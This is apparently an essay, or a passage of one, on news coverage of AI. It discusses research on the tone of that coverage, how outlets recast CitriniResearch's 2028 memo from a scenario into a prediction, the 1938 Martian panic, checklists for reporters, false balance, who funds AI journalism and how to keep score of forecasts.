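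Later studies found a similar interest in products outside Britain. Hernandes and Corsi sorted 3,560 articles published by 13 popular Brazilian outlets between July 2023 and February 2024. Almost a third were about AI at work and another 23% were about products, while job losses came up but weren't a dominant subject. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* (Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,466 articles and found that coverage moved from concern towards optimism after ChatGPT appeared. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (Lewis, Markowitz and Bunquin, 2024) examined nearly a million tweets by American journalists and found that their tone initially became more positive after ChatGPT's launch.

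The best evidence for the charge of alarmism comes from North America. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and had two AI models judge the tone of each. A North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8%.

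The comparison articles weren't a random sample of the news, however. Piper and Pearman took them from search results that mentioned AI only in passing or matched by accident, as "Air India" did. They also found that North American articles were 15 percentage points more likely to teach a cautionary lesson about AI, but the gap shrank to 5 points after they adjusted for tone. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article about a real danger is negative because of the danger.

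News outlets also differ in which AI dangers they cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 31,252 articles from six countries and found that they covered social, economic and environmental harms most often. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other people misusing AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about its social and economic effects. The sample leans towards free websites because the researchers' software could download fewer than a fifth of the articles on their list.

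Most of these samples end in 2024, before the 2026 essays appeared. The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, it reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders, Musk 27%, Nvidia's Jensen Huang 13% and Dario Amodei 4%. These four company heads together received more than three-quarters of the coverage, though an article can mention someone without interviewing them.

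None of this research checked whether the articles were accurate. Counting positive and negative articles can't show whether the press exaggerates, because a positive article about a product that works and a negative one about a real break-in can both be accurate.

### Whether doomsday stories distract readers

Some critics worry that stories about AI destroying humanity distract people from the harm it already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI was capable of causing or,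 in the later experiments, how likely and serious the outcomes were.

The doomsday headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and that many tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce three or four false positives by chance. After correction for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

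This is good evidence of how a few headlines affect a reader within minutes, but it doesn't show what months of repetition would do. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't study newsrooms, where an editor who sends the only technology reporter to cover superintelligence has nobody left to investigate a biased hiring tool.

### How a scenario became a prediction

CitriniResearch subtitled its memo "A Thought Exercise in Financial History, from the Future", called it a scenario rather than a prediction, and wrote near the end, "We are certain some of these scenarios won't materialize." Much of this framing disappeared within two days.

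The simplest way outlets turned the memo's scenario into a forecast was by changing the verb, as in ForkLog's *Citrini Research Predicts Economic Collapse Due to AI*. Pandey (2025), in *AI Boom Could Spark 2028 Economic Crisis*, a slideshow for the Indian broadcaster NDTV that carries the wrong year, wrote that the memo "predicts the S&P 500 could fall nearly 40 per cent". Invezz's *Citrini research* used no reporting verb in its headline, "S&P 500 to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028", although the article itself uses the word "scenario". The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) correctly mentions a "thought experiment" in the line under the headline, but uses "predicts" in a summary that the site says an AI wrote.

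The memo's narrator, writing in the past tense, says of companies that profit from their customers' inertia, "Their moats were made of friction. And friction was going to zero." Fortune (2026) changed "were" to "[are]" and "was" to "[is]", and in the passage before them changed "was disrupted" to "[will be] disrupted". Square brackets are a normal way to fit a quotation into a sentence, but here they turned a fictional narrator's memories into a claim by CitriniResearch about the future. The same article calls the scenario "fictional, hypothetical but scarily plausible", so its writer knew the memo was fiction.

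Some coverage also changed the memo's numbers. Invezz wrote that the unemployment figure had "triggered a 38% drawdown" in the S&P 500. In the memo, shares fall 2% on the day the figure comes out, and 38% is the total loss since October 2026. *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (Turakhiya, 2026) uses the careful verb "models" in its title but puts the index at 3,500, 56% below 8,000. The figure apparently comes from a worse outcome that the memo's narrator only fears, in which mortgages fail and shares drop about as far as they did in the 2008 crisis.

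Good writers also described the scenario as a prediction. Lichtenberg called the memo "financial fiction" in his first sentence but later wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". Krugman compared the memo to a radio play but also referred to what the firm "predicts". CitriniResearch shares the blame, because it filled the memo with realistic headlines and ended it with statements of certainty. Still, an accurate verb takes no more space. Bloomberg, for example, wrote that the researchers "imagine a scenario two years from now".

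The difference matters to readers with savings. They have much more reason to sell if they think a successful research firm expects shares to fall by 38% than if they know the firm imagined such a fall and gave no odds.

### The Martian panic of 1938

Krugman used Orson Welles's 1938 broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* to explain why a story might frighten investors. He thought the Depression and the approach of war had primed Americans to panic, just as tariffs and the prospect of an attack on Iran had primed investors in February 2026. He also repeated the usual account that thousands of people fled their homes, packed churches and jammed switchboards.

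Historians doubt much of that account. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in *Slate* in 2013 that newspapers had hugely exaggerated the panic. On the night of the broadcast, a ratings company telephoned about 5,000 households to ask what they were listening to. Only 2% named Welles's programme, and nobody described it as news. Far more people were listening to a comedy show on another network. News agencies gathered scattered anecdotes, and editors presented them as a national event. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio, so they had a motive to make it look irresponsible.

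They didn't entirely invent the fear. The psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated in 1940 that six million people had heard the play and more than a million had been frightened, though Pooley and Socolow think his figures are too high. The historian A. Brad Schwartz read nearly 2,000 letters that listeners wrote afterwards. Some had been terrified, but very few had run from their homes.

Krugman's comparison therefore also shows how reporters can exaggerate a reaction. Asia Business Daily's *S&P 500 Index May Drop 38% in Two Years* said that foreign media had "collectively pointed to a single report as the key factor" in Wall Street's plunge, but Choe's account of that Monday didn't mention the memo. There is much better evidence for the fall in share prices than for the panic of 1938, but not for what caused the fall.

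### Questions to ask before publishing

The best-known checklist for AI reporters is by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton. In September 2022 they published eighteen common pitfalls, drawn from more than fifty articles in major outlets. Several apply directly to disruption essays:

- making unjustified claims about future progress
- comparing AI uncritically with historical transformations such as the Industrial Revolution
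- treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral
- repeating phrases from publicity material
- giving performance figures without any margin of error

The Associated Press similarly advises its reporters not to attribute human characteristics to AI systems. Journalists have described AI in human terms since at least 1958, when they wrote about the perceptron.

Nearly every item on Kapoor and Narayanan's list guards against making AI sound more capable than it is. They wrote it two months before ChatGPT appeared, and a reporter who had relied on it alone since then would rarely have caught an underestimate. Five more general questions work in both directions:

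1. **What kind of claim is it?** It may be a scenario, a forecast, a report or a plan, and one essay may contain all four. When Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed a training run, he was reporting a decision. His statements about what a slowdown would achieve were forecasts.
2. **By what date, and how likely?** If the author hasn't given a probability, a reporter can ask for one, and can tell readers if the author declines. Shumer's figure of 20% came up only when he was defending his essay. Outside estimates sometimes exist too. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* (2026) showed a prediction market giving the memo's scenario a 29% chance in June, while the company's own model gave it 18.9%. Such numbers mean little until the reporter has read exactly what would count as a "yes".
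3. **What does the author stand to gain, and how have earlier claims turned out?** The second half of the question is more useful, because almost everyone who knows the subject well has some interest in it.
4. **What evidence doesn't come from the author?** Five articles that all cite Shumer are one source. METR's measurements and the government's employment figures are independent of him.
5. **What would show that the claim is wrong?** An author who can't answer hasn't made a forecast. A good answer also tells the reporter when to return to the story.

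The first question usually decides the verb:

| Kind of statement | Suitable verbs | What readers also need |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | imagines, describes | That the author doesn't claim it is likely |
| Forecast | predicts, expects | The date and probability, or the fact that there are none |
| Report | found, measured | Who did the measuring, and how |
| Plan | plans, proposes | What the author has already done about it |

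Headline writers like "warns" because it fits all four, which is also why it tells readers so little.

### One story rewritten

Invezz's article on the memo opens by describing a "sweeping and provocative macro-analysis" and "a sobering vision of a financial future". With only the information available on 23 February, its headline and opening could have been:

> **AI wrecks the economy by 2028 in research firm's fictional memo**
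>
> CitriniResearch, which sells research to investors, has published an imaginary memo from June 2028. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that US unemployment is 10.2%, compared with about 4.3% now, and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak. The firm calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" and gives no probability. In the memo, the first clear sign of trouble comes this October, when job openings fall below 5.5 million. The idea came from Alap Shah, who runs an AI company.

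The paragraph covers the type of claim, the dates, the lack of a stated probability, the authors' interests, one independent figure and an early test. Fewer people would probably click on this headline, so an editor at a website funded by advertising might object to the lost revenue.

The firm's record belongs further down the article. Lichtenberg reports that CitriniResearch became the top finance newsletter on Substack after spotting early investments in AI and weight-loss drugs. That is a good reason to listen to its share recommendations, but picking shares is a different skill from foreseeing recessions. The article should also mention Shah's background. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* describes him as an investor and entrepreneur, so a reporter could ask what he and van Geelen owned or had bet against when they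 published. The answer might be innocent, but readers thinking of selling would want to know it.

### When calm coverage is the mistake

Journalists who learn only to distrust alarming forecasts will sometimes miss a disaster. On 31 January 2020, the news site Vox tweeted, "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." and deleted the tweet in March. On 1 February, the *Washington Post* ran a headline telling Americans to "get a grippe" because flu was a much bigger threat than the coronavirus, "for now". Shumer's comparison with Covid is persuasive partly because readers remember this kind of coverage.

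Vox had made a forecast and put the chance at zero. The *Post*'s headline was accurate as a report, since flu was killing thousands of Americans and the new virus was not known to have killed any. But readers wanted to know what would happen next, and current case numbers are a poor guide to the future when cases are growing exponentially. Ten infections that double every three days become about 10,000 in a month and 10 million in two.

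The blogger Scott Alexander, who later rewrote the drafts of *AI 2027*, argued in April 2020 that few experts could have known in January that the pandemic was coming. He thought failing to predict it was a smaller error than failing to prepare for it, because a 10% chance was enough to justify preparing and hardly anyone told the public so. *Big bang, low bar* takes a similar view of AI. It disputes a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Its title refers to the idea that the larger a possible harm is, the lower the probability at which it deserves serious attention.

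That principle needs a limit, or any author could make a claim newsworthy by raising the number of imagined deaths. Reporters need a reason, independent of the author, to think the probability isn't negligible. They had one in January 2020, because the Chinese government had just locked down a city of 11 million people.

### False balance

Reporters often protect themselves by quoting someone from each side, but this can mislead readers. A 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff covered 636 articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although scientists overwhelmingly held that people contribute.

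The same criticism applies to some claims about AI but not to others. Once a computer has checked an AI's proof of a theorem, quoting a professor who doubts that machines can do mathematics creates false balance. But informed people disagree by decades about when AI will outperform most office workers. A reporter who quotes only Kokotajlo, or only the superforecasters who expect to wait until 2047, hides that disagreement. Printing several people's predicted dates with their forecasting records is fairer than printing two opposing quotations, and it takes little more room.

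Kapoor and Narayanan point out a subtler problem, in which reporters attribute a technology's limitations to "skeptics". METR's time horizons, for instance, are defined at a 50% success rate, so a reporter who writes "critics say the AI fails half the time" makes part of the definition sound like an opinion.

### Experts who work for the companies

Only OpenAI could have revealed that its agents finished 46% of certain research tasks in October, so a reporter who refused to use company sources would miss some of the best available evidence. A sensible reporter would attribute the figure to OpenAI, ask how it was calculated and find out whether any outsider has seen the data. Companies sometimes give outsiders access, as Anthropic did when METR spent eleven weeks inside the company.

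Admissions that seem to hurt the speaker deserve some extra trust, but reporters should consider whether the same admission could help the speaker with another audience. Google DeepMind's statement that AI hadn't noticeably sped up its progress might disappoint investors but reassure regulators.

Quoting academics instead doesn't remove the problem. The Reuters Institute's 2019 factsheet, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, describes academics as valuable sources of first-hand experience and technical knowledge in a field full of industry hype. But many AI professors also consult for companies, own shares in them or take their research money. Hernandes and Corsi describe Canadian research in which experts tended to present controversies in ways that favoured the institutions they spoke for. The same could apply to academics whose university has just opened an AI institute. Journalists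 can disclose an academic's ties in a few words, as in "a Stanford professor who advises Google", and let readers decide how much they matter.

### Who pays for the reporter

Because newsrooms have cut specialist staff, charities have begun to pay for some AI reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, for instance, pays early-career journalists to work at outlets that have included *Time* and NBC News. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Coefficient Giving's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

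Critics object that such donors can shape the news without interfering in any article. If they pay for ten reporters to cover the dangers of advanced AI and nobody pays for ten to cover its uses in farming, readers will see more about the dangers. Reporters who hope for another grant may also avoid annoying the donors.

Defenders reply that the host newsroom chooses and edits the stories, and that donors have no say in them. They can also cite Brennen's finding about British coverage, since a newsroom without a specialist is likely to depend on company announcements. Other sources of money aren't neutral either. In 2023, OpenAI gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Several large publishers license their articles to OpenAI, while *The New York Times* is suing it.

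Both sides have a point. Disclosure answers only part of the criticism, because readers learn who paid for an article but not which stories went uncovered. Researchers could measure the effect of donor funding by comparing the subjects and sources of donor-funded reporters with those of colleagues on the same beat. Until someone does, readers have to take both the accusation of bias and the assurance of independence largely on trust.

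### Keeping score

Newsrooms publish many more forecasts than they check. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Mouynes (2026) graded 135 annual outlooks from fifteen institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund, over ten years. She used public rules, and a second researcher scored every outlook independently. Only about 22 of the outlooks (16%) named the event that went on to move markets. Three predictions explained how an event would affect an investor's holdings.

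Mouynes's main complaint is that the outlooks can't be proved wrong, because they give no odds or deadlines. Statements such as "AI is a risk" are themes rather than forecasts.

Her sample is closer to ten independent cases than to 135, because about fourteen outlooks a year faced the same surprise, and one unforeseeable event could make nearly all of them fail together. She calls the banks' targets for the S&P 500 "worse than a coin flip", but supports this with two years, 2022 and 2023, and a coin would be wrong twice in a row a quarter of the time. She also runs a firm that gives geopolitical advice, so she competes with some of the institutions she graded.

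Mouynes is most persuasive about forecasters who become famous for one success. The lecturer Jiang Xueqin won a large following by predicting the war between the United States and Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. He has also made hundreds of other predictions, most of them wrong or still unresolved. Someone who makes 200 predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, will get about ten right and can publicise only those. Mouynes then praises a statistical model for predicting all four semi-finalists of this summer's football World Cup, but that is also a single success and needs the same caution.

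Some journalists already score themselves. Since 2019 Vox's Future Perfect section has published predictions for the coming year with a probability for each, and has graded them in public when the year is over. An editor could do the same for other people's claims by putting a date in the calendar on the day a story runs:

| Claim | When to return to it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shumer: disruption of office work in one to five years, probably less | February 2027 | Hiring and pay in law, finance and accounting |
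| CitriniResearch's scenario: 487,000 new weekly claims for unemployment benefit | Autumn 2027 | The government's weekly figures |
| AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 | January 2028 | Whether any laboratory relies on AI researchers alone |
| Aschenbrenner: "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 | January 2029 | Whether his letter defined the term |
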